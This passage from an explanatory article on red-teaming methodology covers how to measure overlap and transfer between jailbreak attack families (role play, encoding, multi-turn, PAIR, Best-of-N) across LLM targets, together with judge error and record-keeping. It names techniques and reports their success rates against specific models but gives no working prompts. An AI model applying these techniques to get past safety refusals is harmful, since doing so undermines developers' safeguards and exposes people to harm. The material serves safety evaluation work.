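# Measuring redundancy and transfer among attack families in red-teaming suites

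## What a red-teaming suite records

Red teaming means attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. In AI, it mostly concerns large language models, which are programs that answer text with text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. *Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, lists jailbreaks among several tools of red teaming. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that pull the model off its intended task.

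Much red teaming involves no counting. Drawing on their experience at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Benchmarks measure harms that have already been defined, while red teams often look for new ones. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call some red teaming a kind of existence proof, because one success shows that the weakness exists.

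A red-teaming suite is a standing collection of attacks that testers run on a list of harmful requests and score so that they can count the results. When the number of attacks is part of the evidence, including a second attack that works on the same requests as the first means counting the same finding twice. If testers only want to show that an attack can succeed, the second attack only wastes some time.

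### The parts of a suite

*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a red-teaming suite as a library of attacks, a corpus of harmful prompts and a judge. The model under test is the fourth part of the setup.

A behaviour is one harmful request in the test set, also called a "seed prompt", "base prompt" or "attacker goal". An attack is a procedure that turns such a request into an input meant to make the model comply. For example, role play casts the model as a character who would answer, and encoding rewrites the request in a cipher or an unusual script. Attacks that share a technique form an attack family. The target is the model together with any safeguards around it, such as input and output filters. The judge is the person or program that decides from the response whether the attack succeeded.

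*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a current suite of this sort. The suite has 264 behaviours, 24 for each of eleven categories of harm, and twelve attacks, of which the paper reports eleven. The targets are eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The suite treats the type of harm and the type of attack as separate dimensions, so any attack can be used with any of the harmful requests, which is necessary for comparing two attacks request by request.

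Most attacks have settings, such as the character, the cipher or the number of turns. A variant is one attack with all its settings fixed, and testers run and score each variant separately. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count more than 10<sup>8</sup> valid combinations that can be made from 67 building blocks in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. Every real suite is therefore a small sample of the variants its makers could have run.

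The judge usually gets too little scrutiny. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on 50 behaviours against three models and scored the results in three ways. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases counted 144 of its 150 attempts as successes, while a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4. On one target model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) concludes more generally that inconsistent judging affects comparisons between attacks, models and defences.

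Maple and colleagues checked the MLCommons benchmark's judge against human labels on 859 responses. It missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. Those rates can't hold for the benchmark's own responses, because a judge with a 37.9% false-alarm rate would flag at least that share of any large batch, even an entirely harmless one, and the benchmark's overall unsafe rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge presumably does better on the benchmark than on the labelled responses, but the published figures don't show how much better.

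### From outcomes to a success rate

The record of success or failure for every attack on every behaviour, for one target, is the outcome table. Write $x_{ij} = 1$ if attack $i$ succeeds on behaviour $j$, and $0$ if it fails. With $n$ behaviours, the attack success rate (ASR) of attack $i$ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_{ij}.$$

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rate is the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that worked. The difference matters when an attack gets several tries, because a common rule counts a behaviour as broken if any try succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues show that if each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore breaks a behaviour about 60% of the time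 when it gets 90 attempts.

Some papers divide successes by attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a ratio of 17 to 1. Participants broke the Claude model on 13 of 37 behaviours and the Gemini model on all 37, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. Both counts are legitimate, but only the count by behaviour shows whether two attacks succeed on the same requests.

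A suite can also record fewer distinct attempts than it appears to. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) examines attacks that draw many samples and keep the first success. In one arm of the experiment, all the stored responses were real model outputs, but they amounted to one attempt repeated. Repetition adds something only if there is randomness in how the attack writes its prompt, in the target, or in the target's defences.

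### A running example

In this invented example, a suite runs four attacks against one model on 100 behaviours. A and B are role-play attacks, C uses encoding, and D spreads the request over several turns.

| Behaviours broken by | A | B | C | D | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 8 |
| A and B only | ✓ | ✓ | | | 26 |
| A, B and D only | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | 4 |
| C and D only | | | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |
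| A only | ✓ | | | | 4 |
| B only | | ✓ | | | 2 |
| C only | | | ✓ | | 12 |
| D only | | | | ✓ | 5 |
| None | | | | | 36 |
| **ASR** | 42% | 40% | 23% | 20% | |

A tester who has time for two attacks and sees only the bottom row would run A and B, which together break 44 behaviours. A and C together break 57, although C's own success rate is not much more than half of B's. B adds little to A because 38 of B's 40 successes are on behaviours that A also breaks.

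The pattern is plausible. In the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, while encoding attacks stayed below 15%. Role play is also common among the attacks people try. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) found impersonation and fictional scenarios in 696 dialogues of a red-teaming challenge, 51% of the total. A suite built by collecting what people try will therefore contain many As and Bs.

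Two quantities describe what went wrong with the tester's choice. Union coverage is the share of behaviours on which at least one attack in a set succeeds. If $B_i$ is the set of behaviours that attack $i$ breaks, the union coverage of a set of attacks $S$ is

$$\mathrm{UC}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\,\bigcup_{i \in S} B_i\,\Bigr|.$$

For all four attacks it is 64%. Marginal gain is the union coverage that an attack adds to the attacks already chosen:

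$$\mathrm{MG}(a \mid S) = \mathrm{UC}(S \cup \{a\}) - \mathrm{UC}(S).$$

With A already chosen, B adds 2 percentage points, D adds 8 and C adds 15. These gains depend on which attacks are already in the set. Once C is included too, D adds only 5, because C has already broken three of the behaviours that D would have contributed. For the same reason, removing two attacks can lower the total by much more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing B from the full suite lowers it by 2 points and removing A lowers it by 4, but removing both lowers it by 32.

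Success rates alone don't show any of this. The union coverage of two attacks can be anywhere from the larger ASR to the sum of the two, capped at 100%. For A and B, that range is 42% to 82%, and for A and C it is 42% to 65%. Only the behaviour-by-behaviour record shows that A and C are the better pair, despite their lower maximum.

In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) propose union coverage as a standard figure for the variants of a single attack, and criticise published papers for seldom including the overlap needed to compute it. One of their cases is PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. They ran it with three templates, built on role play, logical appeal and appeal to authority. After three rounds of rewriting, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of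 100 behaviours against Mistral-7B, and their union coverage was 88%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best template reached 75% and union coverage was 93%.

So variants of one attack can overlap far less than A and B do, and a shared label doesn't prove that attacks are redundant. But some of the 19-point gap on Mistral-7B may be due to chance, because each variant had only one run of attempts. A second run of the authority template alone would probably have succeeded on a few new behaviours too.

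### Redundancy and transfer

Redundancy is the degree to which other attacks in the suite succeed in the same cases as a given attack. A tester can assess it by comparing two columns of one outcome table, by eye or with a correlation statistic. Transfer occurs when an attack found on one target also succeeds against another, so assessing it requires results for the same attack on two targets. The running example has only one target, so its data can show redundancy but not transfer.

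*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) defines transferability as the fraction of tasks hijacked on a source model that are also hijacked on a target model. Prompt injections that worked on GPT-5 transferred at an average rate of 82.5%, and those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 at 39.1%. Dziemian and colleagues also found that transfer depended on the source model when they reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of those collected against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Transfer is therefore directional, unlike the overlap between attacks A and B, which is 38 behaviours whichever attack one starts from.

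Transfer also depends on how the two models are related, a factor only when the target changes. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested all 380 pairings of 20 open-weight models and found that jailbreaks transferred better between models with similar internal representations of the same prompts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found similar patterns of vulnerability in models from the same developer.

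Answering one question therefore doesn't answer the other. Suppose the developer of the model in the example trains its successor to refuse A's framing. B might fail along with A or keep working, and the 38 shared behaviours aren't enough to tell which. C could fail on a smaller model for a reason unrelated to safety. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that small models may be unable to read an encoded request, so testing them with advanced encodings would probably waste resources.

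### Three decisions that depend on the difference

Choosing which attacks to run on a new target requires knowing both how the attacks overlap and how well their past results transfer. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested running attacks in order of past ASR, using a library of 30 attacks that *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) had reproduced from published papers in a common testing harness. Against GPT-5.2, the attack with the highest past ASR broke 36% of new behaviours, and the top five together broke 77%. Past ASR became a poorer guide when the experimenters put defences around the model, which is a failure of transfer. Sorting by past ASR also doesn't account for overlap; in the running example, it would put B second. A language model that ranked the attacks for each request, with an instruction to vary the families near the top, reached 39% and 79%. It also considered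 how well each attack suited the request, so the small improvement can't be attributed to variety alone.

Testers usually reuse a suite on later models. B's marginal gain of 2 points is therefore a weak reason to delete B from the suite, though it is a fair reason to skip B when testing this model again. On the next model, A may fail where B succeeds. Before deleting B, a tester needs evidence that the two attacks also succeed and fail together on other targets.

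If the next version of the model withstands A and B, its developer could truthfully claim to have defeated two attacks, but judging by the table, this is little more than defeating one. Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 variants in search of universal jailbreaks, which they define as variants with an ASR above 75% in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but state that this result does not guarantee security. What 1,500 failures imply about the other hundred million variants depends on how much the variants duplicate one another. Running more variants on GPT-5.6 Sol would not show whether the result holds for its successor, because that is a question of transfer.

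## Collecting results that can be compared

The running example is easy to read because all four attacks were tested on the same 100 behaviours and every verdict in the table is correct. Real results rarely meet both conditions. Testers take attacks from different papers, give them different numbers of attempts and sometimes score them with different judges. Each of these differences can hide overlap between two attacks or make it appear where there is none, and is hard to correct for later. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their paper on success rates because existing logs didn't contain enough detail to reanalyse.

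### Filling in the table

A team that wants to measure overlap can collect its data as follows:

1. List the behaviours and the variants in advance, and run every variant on every behaviour. Each variant needs its own row because, as Maple and colleagues found, other settings of the same attack can break other behaviours.
2. Freeze the target: the model version, the developer's standing instructions, the sampling settings and any filters.
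3. Give every variant the same number of attempts per behaviour. Add the unmodified request as one more variant, with the same number of attempts.
4. Save all the responses and score them with one judge.
5. Repeat the whole procedure at least once, starting from each attack's first step.
6. Keep the result of every attempt in every cell, and compute averages only from those.

Sampling settings can strongly affect attack success rates when each request is tried many times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 2 under 49 settings, some of which make the model's choice of words more random. Under most settings, a single response succeeded near 20% of the time. But when they counted a request as broken if any of 49 responses succeeded, the more random settings scored much higher. Two attacks run at different settings can therefore have similar success rates with one attempt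 and very different rates with 49.

A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges, used only open-weight models, partly because companies update or withdraw their models without notice. Testers who must use a hosted model can limit the problem by running all the attacks over the same few days in mixed order, so that a silent update doesn't fall between one attack and another.

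Step 5 repeats the whole run rather than giving an attack more attempts, because five attempts within one run are still a single trial of the procedure. Rerun agreement measures how much A differs from itself between runs. Without a second run, a tester can't know whether A and B differ by more than that.

### Thirty attacks under one judge

Published success rates are a poor substitute for running the attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks, with the original code for 22 and only the text of the paper for the other 8, and tested each under conditions matched as closely as possible to its own paper. The rebuilt attacks scored on average only 0.26 percentage points above the published figures, but this average is small because the errors cancel. Individual gaps ran from −16 to +20 points and averaged 5.7 points in absolute size. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in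 *Paper2Skill*, rebuilt six attacks by another method and found larger gaps behind a similarly close average. The rebuilt attacks averaged 72.65% against a published 72.86%, while single attacks differed from their published rates by as much as 34 points in one direction and 37.5 in the other.

Small details of the code account for some of this. The *Jailbreak Foundry* agents rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code. Without it, the average success rate fell from 86.3% to 66.5%, and one attack's rate fell by 48.6 points. Two teams that run "the same attack" from the same paper may therefore be running quite different variants.

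The project then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, and GPT-4o as the only judge. The resulting table of attacks by models is very uneven:

| Target | Mean ASR | Range and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | No attack below 50%; several at 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | Six attacks at 0%; the highest at 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | Fifteen attacks at 0%; one at 82% |

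The ranking of techniques also changes from model to model. Attacks that write the request as code, equations or another formal structure averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. One attack that places the harmful request alongside another task reached 94% on GPT-5.1, 100% on Qwen3-14B and 0% on GPT-OSS-120B. These differences are too large to come from a few misjudged responses, and they are a good reason to test on more than one model. The exact rates are a poor guide to current systems, though, because none of the ten targets, which include GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is a frontier model today.

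Each entry in this table is an average over behaviours, so the table does not show how much the attacks overlap. A study of redundancy would need the files in which the software saves a result for each request. Comparing attacks would still be complicated, because each one ran with the number of attempts used in its own paper.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the number and arrangement of attempts can change a comparison. On the model Vicuna-7B, they compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, with an attack that repeatedly rephrases it. DeepInception scored 32% with one response per request, and rephrasing scored 64% with five parallel searches of up to five rounds each. When they allowed DeepInception five responses and cut rephrasing to a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception scored 66% and rephrasing scored 16%.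 A tester would have picked rephrasing from the first comparison and DeepInception from the second. The number of responses can't explain the whole reversal, because cutting the searches also removed four of the five starting points. They also ran the experiment only once.

Comparisons sometimes allow one method many more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG was scored on a single response.

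Extra attempts distort measures of redundancy by making a weak attack look distinct. Suppose the running example also included an attack E with a 1% chance of success on any attempt, whatever the behaviour. With one attempt per behaviour, E would be expected to break 0.36 of the 36 behaviours that the other four attacks leave unbroken. With 90 attempts per behaviour, it would be expected to break about 21, a bigger marginal gain than the 15 behaviours C adds to A. E's successes would also be random, so they wouldn't correlate with those of any other attack in the suite, and E would look like a new technique. But A or B might have broken just as many of the 36 with 90 attempts.

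The table should include the unmodified request, because an attack adds very little if it breaks only the behaviours that repeating the request also breaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified requests from Llama 2 7B at a very random setting, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks reported 88% for the best one on that model, with a similar number of attempts. The two figures come from different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but most of the other jailbreaks in the earlier study scored below 60%. Nguyen and colleagues gave the same model each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times at an ordinary setting. A language-model judge counted 50% of the requests as broken, and a rough manual check put the figure at 42%.

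Attacks given the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of compute, because some call a second model many times before they send anything to the target. Testers can log those calls separately. If they also save the attempts in order, they can recompute the table for any smaller number of attempts, at least for attacks whose attempts are independent or form a single sequence. If a run stops at its first success and a stricter judge later rejects that response, there are no further responses to score. Using all the attempts is safer, at least on a random sample of behaviours.

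### What judge errors do to a correlation

The phi coefficient is the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of behaviours that both attacks break, $n_{00}$ the number that neither breaks, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers that only the first or only the second breaks. If the first attack breaks $s_1$ of the $n$ behaviours in total and the second breaks $s_2$, then

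$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{s_1\,(n-s_1)\,s_2\,(n-s_2)}}.$$

For attacks A and B, the four counts are 38, 56, 4 and 2, and phi is 0.88.

Now suppose that the judge recognises 80% of true successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures, with errors that strike each cell independently. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the expected measured rate: the share of successes the judge recognises times the true rate, plus the share of failures it flags times the remainder. For A that is 0.8 × 42% + 0.1 × 58%, or 39.4%. The covariance between two attacks, which is the numerator of the correlation, shrinks by the square of the difference between the judge's two rates, here 0.7² = 0.49. On average the tester would see this:

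| | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of A | 42% | 39.4% |
| ASR of B | 40% | 38.0% |
| Phi between A and B | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Marginal gain of B after A | 2 points | 12.6 points |
| Marginal gain of C after A | 15 points | 16.6 points |

The success rates look fine, but the correlation has fallen by half, and B now seems almost as useful an addition as C. A judge that is good enough for reporting ASR can therefore be inadequate for measuring overlap.

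Errors that recur across attacks have the opposite effect and can make unrelated attacks look partly redundant. Suppose that attacks F and G each break 20 of 100 behaviours and share 4, the overlap expected by chance, so phi is 0. If the judge wrongly flags the responses to both attacks on the same 20 of the 64 behaviours that neither broke, each attack appears to break 40 behaviours, with 24 shared, and phi rises to 0.33.

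Requests that aren't really harmful have the same effect, because nearly every attack "succeeds" on them. In the set of 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed, the published success rates without any attack ranged from 31% to 52%, depending on the model. They judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly violated the policy it was supposed to test.

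A judge that helps to build the attacks is another source of shared errors. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the prompts for a persuasion attack, chose promising attempts for PAIR and served as a final judge for all the attacks. Two attacks guided by the same judge may both shift towards responses that it scores too highly. The persuasion attack ranked first under this judge, at 52.7%, but scored 6.7% under a separate classifier. The two judges also define success differently, so the gap doesn't prove bias, but it is a good reason to use a different model for the final scoring.

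### How accurate real judges are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. One set had 400 responses from four models under five attacks. The other had 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks, and is harder to judge because it excludes outright refusals. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that only their methods differed.

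The best judge, JADES, splits each request into sub-questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failures as successes. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, reached 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. JailbreakBench's judge gives a single overall verdict. It agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the harder set, but 35% of the responses it labeled successes were failures according to those labels. JADES and the first set come from the same team, but JADES also scored highest on the second set, so this connection can't fully explain its lead.

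Other judges do much worse. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 labelled responses. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the true successes, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Three small general-purpose models with a short set of instructions found between 6% and 65% of the successes. Gao did not tune the instructions, so better wording might help, but many testers don't tune theirs either. To correct the classifier's results, Gao proposes multiplying the measured ASR by the share of flagged responses that are real successes. This corrects the average but doesn't identify which cells are wrong, so the measured overlap between attacks stays distorted.

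A judge's overall accuracy isn't enough, because two attacks may draw different kinds of responses. Mu's paper sets out to compare the judges across attack families but gives no figures by family. *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes closer to that comparison, with 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under five attacks. Judge accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the behaviour, and averaged only slightly above a coin flip. This average makes the judges look worse than they are, because people labelled only responses that a first judge had flagged, which leaves out the easy refusals. For the same reason, the study can't count successful attacks that the first judge missed.

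Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request, gained the most from false alarms. False alarms build up over repeated attempts just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, an attack that never succeeds will appear to break 39.5% of behaviours after 50 attempts at each.

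Safeguards also change the judge's accuracy. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) measured agreement between judges and people with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The HarmBench judge scored 0.64 on targets without defences and 0.80 on defended ones. If the correlation between two attacks rises after a developer adds a filter, part of the rise may be due to less noisy scoring.

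Teams therefore need to check the judge on their own data. Timm and colleagues compared their leaderboard's judge with 600 human labels and found 89.0% agreement. They drew 400 of the examples from two models on which attacks succeeded fairly often, balancing apparent successes and failures and covering five domains of harm. They drew the other 200 at random from two models on which attacks rarely succeeded. A study of overlap should also balance the sample by attack family and include responses to the same behaviour under several attacks, since only those can show whether the judge makes the same mistake across attacks.

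### Attacks that almost always fail or almost always succeed

If two attacks each break 2 of 100 behaviours, phi is −0.02 when they share none, 0.49 when they share one and 1 when they share both. One changed verdict can move phi from about zero to about 0.5, so the coefficient means very little at such low success rates. If an attack breaks nothing, phi is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

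On well-defended models, some attacks often never succeed, and the phi coefficient is undefined for any pair that includes one of them. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, 15 of the 30 attacks scored 0% on GPT-OSS-120B, so at most 105 of the 435 pairs can have a phi coefficient. The failure of those 15 attacks doesn't show that they are redundant with one another, because each may have failed for a different reason.

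High success rates also make overlap hard to interpret. Two attacks in that table scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1, so both must succeed on at least 84% of behaviours, and they would both succeed on about 85% even if they were unrelated. A tester can make such a pair more informative by counting fewer attempts or adding harder behaviours. For attacks that nearly always fail, more attempts or a weaker target may help. In either case, the tester should use a separate run to choose the behaviours, because choosing them from the results used to calculate the correlation would bias it.

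### Missing cells

Ordinary problems such as account suspensions and judge refusals leave cells missing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting harmful requests to commercial models often got accounts suspended. Mu used a judge model without the usual restrictions because others may refuse to assess harmful text. Cells missing because the judge refused are probably attack successes more often than average.

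Wu and colleagues planned 1,960 tests and obtained a definite verdict in 89.85% of them. Their success rate was 76.0% with unresolved tests counted as failures. The rate would be 84.6% if the unresolved tests were dropped and 86.2% if they were all counted as successes. Reporting both the number of planned tests and the share with a definite verdict, as they did, lets readers work out this range.

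Deliberate gaps in the results do more damage than accidental ones. Suppose a tester runs A, B, C and D in order and, to save money, moves on to the next behaviour as soon as one attack succeeds. The log would list 42 behaviours under A, 2 under B, 15 under C and 5 under D. Union coverage would still be correct, at 64%. But no behaviour would appear under two attacks, so the suite would seem to have no redundancy, and B would seem to hardly ever work. Staged screening, in which only promising attacks go on to the full test, leaves similar gaps.

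A missing result must therefore stay blank rather than be recorded as a zero. Restricting the analysis to behaviours with no blanks works for a small suite, but if each of 30 attacks were missing 10% of its results at random, only about 4% of behaviours would have results for every attack. Comparing attacks two at a time would keep about 81% of behaviours for each pair, but different pairs would be compared on different behaviours.

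### The minimum record for each cell

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that would let someone else check a published success rate. The table below adapts their list to measuring overlap. Some entries will be the same for thousands of cells, so a team can store those once and refer to them by an identifier.

| Record | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour: identifier, exact text, category of harm | Matches results across attacks and exposes requests that aren't harmful |
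| Variant: attack, family, all settings, code version | Separates variants that share a name |
| Target: model version, standing instructions, sampling settings, filters, date | Shows whether two cells came from the same system |
| Run number and random seed | Keeps full reruns apart from attempts within a run |
| Every attempt in order, with prompt, response and reason for stopping | Allows new scoring and smaller attempt limits |
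| Calls to the target and to other models, with text length | Shows the cost of each success |
| Judge: version, instructions, raw score, threshold, verdict on each attempt | Allows a change of judge or threshold |
| Human label, where one exists, and whether the labeller knew the attack | Reveals errors that recur across attacks |
| Final status: success, failure, or missing with the reason | Prevents blanks from turning into failures |

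## Measuring overlap between attacks on one model

Phi is one of several statistics that summarise how much two attacks overlap on one model, and they can rank pairs of attacks differently. They all use the same four counts. For A and B, both attacks succeed on 38 behaviours, only A succeeds on 4, only B succeeds on 2, and neither succeeds on 56. A tester also needs a baseline for comparison, because even unrelated attacks succeed on some of the same behaviours.

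### Joint success, conditional success and Jaccard overlap

The joint success rate is the share of behaviours that both attacks break, which is 38% for A and B. The pair's union coverage is the sum of the two ASRs minus the joint rate.

Conditional success is the share of one attack's successes that another attack also achieves. A breaks 38 of the 40 behaviours that B breaks (95%), and B breaks 38 of the 42 that A breaks (90%). The direction matters because B's marginal gain after A is the 5% of B's successes that A misses, or 2 behaviours.

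Jaccard overlap is the number of behaviours that both attacks break divided by the number that at least one breaks. For A and B it is 38/44, or 0.86. It doesn't depend on the order of the attacks, and it ignores behaviours that neither breaks.

| Pair | Joint success | Second succeeds, given first | First succeeds, given second | Jaccard overlap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 38% | 90% | 95% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
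| A, C | 8% | 19% | 35% | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| A, D | 12% | 29% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| B, C | 8% | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| B, D | 12% | 30% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C, D | 11% | 48% | 55% | 0.34 | 0.38 |

A and D have 12 broken behaviours in common, and C and D have 11, but phi is only half as large for A and D. A breaks 42% of all behaviours, so it would share about 8 with D by chance alone, whereas C would share only about 5.

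Jaccard overlap also has a chance level that depends on the success rates. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, derived it for ecologists who want to know whether two species live in the same places more often than chance would explain. If the two rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the outcomes are unrelated, the expected overlap is

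$$\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1+p_2-p_1p_2}.$$

The overlap expected by chance is 0.26 for A and B, far below the observed 0.86, but it would be 0.82 for two unrelated attacks that each succeed on 90% of behaviours. Chung and colleagues therefore subtract the chance level from the observed overlap, which leaves 0.61 for A and B.

### From phi to union coverage

Phi already allows for chance, and it has an exact relationship with union coverage. Write $p_{12}$ for the joint success rate. Phi is an ordinary correlation, which means the covariance of two outcomes divided by the product of their standard deviations. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so the product of two outcomes is 1 only when both attacks succeed. The average product is therefore $p_{12}$, and the covariance is $p_{12}-p_1p_2$. An outcome that equals 1 with frequency $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Putting these together and rearranging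 gives

$$p_{12} = p_1p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For A and B, $p_1p_2$ is 0.168 and $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)p_2(1-p_2)}$ is 0.242. Multiplying 0.242 by a phi of 0.877 gives 0.212, and adding 0.168 gives the observed joint rate of 0.38.

If A and B were independent, phi would be 0 and their union coverage would be 42% + 40% − 16.8%, or about 65%. Their observed union coverage is 44%, which is 21 percentage points lower because their successes are correlated. A and C together cover 57%, slightly more than the 55% predicted under independence, while C and D cover 32%, less than the predicted 38%.

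The identity holds regardless of what caused the correlation. It also lets a reader calculate a pair's union coverage from a paper that gives only the two ASRs and phi.

### Why phi rarely reaches 1

Two attacks with different ASRs can't succeed on exactly the same behaviours, so their phi can't be 1. If $p_1$ is the smaller rate, the joint success rate is highest when the stronger attack breaks everything that the weaker one breaks, which makes $p_{12}$ equal to $p_1$. Substituting that into the identity gives the ceiling:

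$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}.$$

The maximum possible phi is 0.96 for A and B, whose rates are close, but only 0.59 for A and D. Phi also has a minimum for similar reasons, as *Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019) shows for data on networks. For A and C, phi can range from −0.47 to 0.64.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, provide a real pair of attacks with very different success rates. One is a genetic search that repeatedly recombines stock sentences around the request and keeps the best results. In the other, a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites the request. Against the open-weight model Vicuna-7B, with three runs on each of 100 behaviours, the genetic search succeeded 222 times out of 300 and the rewriting attack 67 times. Both succeeded 61 times. Phi is only 0.21, but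 the highest value possible at these success rates is 0.32. The rewriting attack adds 6 successes in 300 to the genetic search's total, or 2 percentage points. B's marginal gain after A is also 2 points, although phi for A and B is 0.88.

*Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes from phi's dependence on the rates that it is not a particularly useful measure for yes-or-no events. That is too harsh here, because the identity and the comparison with rerun agreement both require raw phi. A reasonable compromise is to report phi with its ceiling, as Yang (2026) does in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* for safety checks on AI agents' actions. Phi is 91% of its ceiling for A and B and 66% for the two attacks on Vicuna. The four counts belong beside the percentage, because an attack that breaks only one behaviour scores 100% if the other attack breaks it too.

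### Statistics from research on classifiers

Most of these measures come from research on combining classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. A group of classifiers does better than its best member only if the members make different mistakes. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compared ten ways to measure that difference, including phi and Yule's Q. Q replaces the denominator of phi with $n_{11}n_{00}+n_{10}n_{01}$. It reaches 1 whenever one attack breaks everything the other breaks, whatever their ASRs, so it avoids phi's ceiling. However, it barely distinguishes strong overlap from complete overlap; for A and B it is 0.99.

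They also include the double-fault rate, the share of cases that both classifiers get wrong. The equivalent for attacks is the share of behaviours that neither attack breaks, which is 56% for A and B. Union coverage is 100% minus this share.

The ten measures mostly agreed with one another but predicted team performance poorly. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers from breast cancer data. The correlation between a team's diversity and its improvement over its best member never exceeded 0.47 in absolute value, whichever measure and combination method they used. Much of their work concerned majority votes, which depend on overlap in a more complicated way than union coverage does. For two attacks, the ASRs and phi determine union coverage exactly.

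With three attacks, the ASRs and pairwise phis no longer determine union coverage. If each attack has an ASR of 50% and phi is 0 for every pair, union coverage can be anywhere from 75% to 100%, depending on how many behaviours all three break. A tester who wants the coverage of a larger set should count it from the outcome table instead of averaging the phis.

### Comparing an attack with itself

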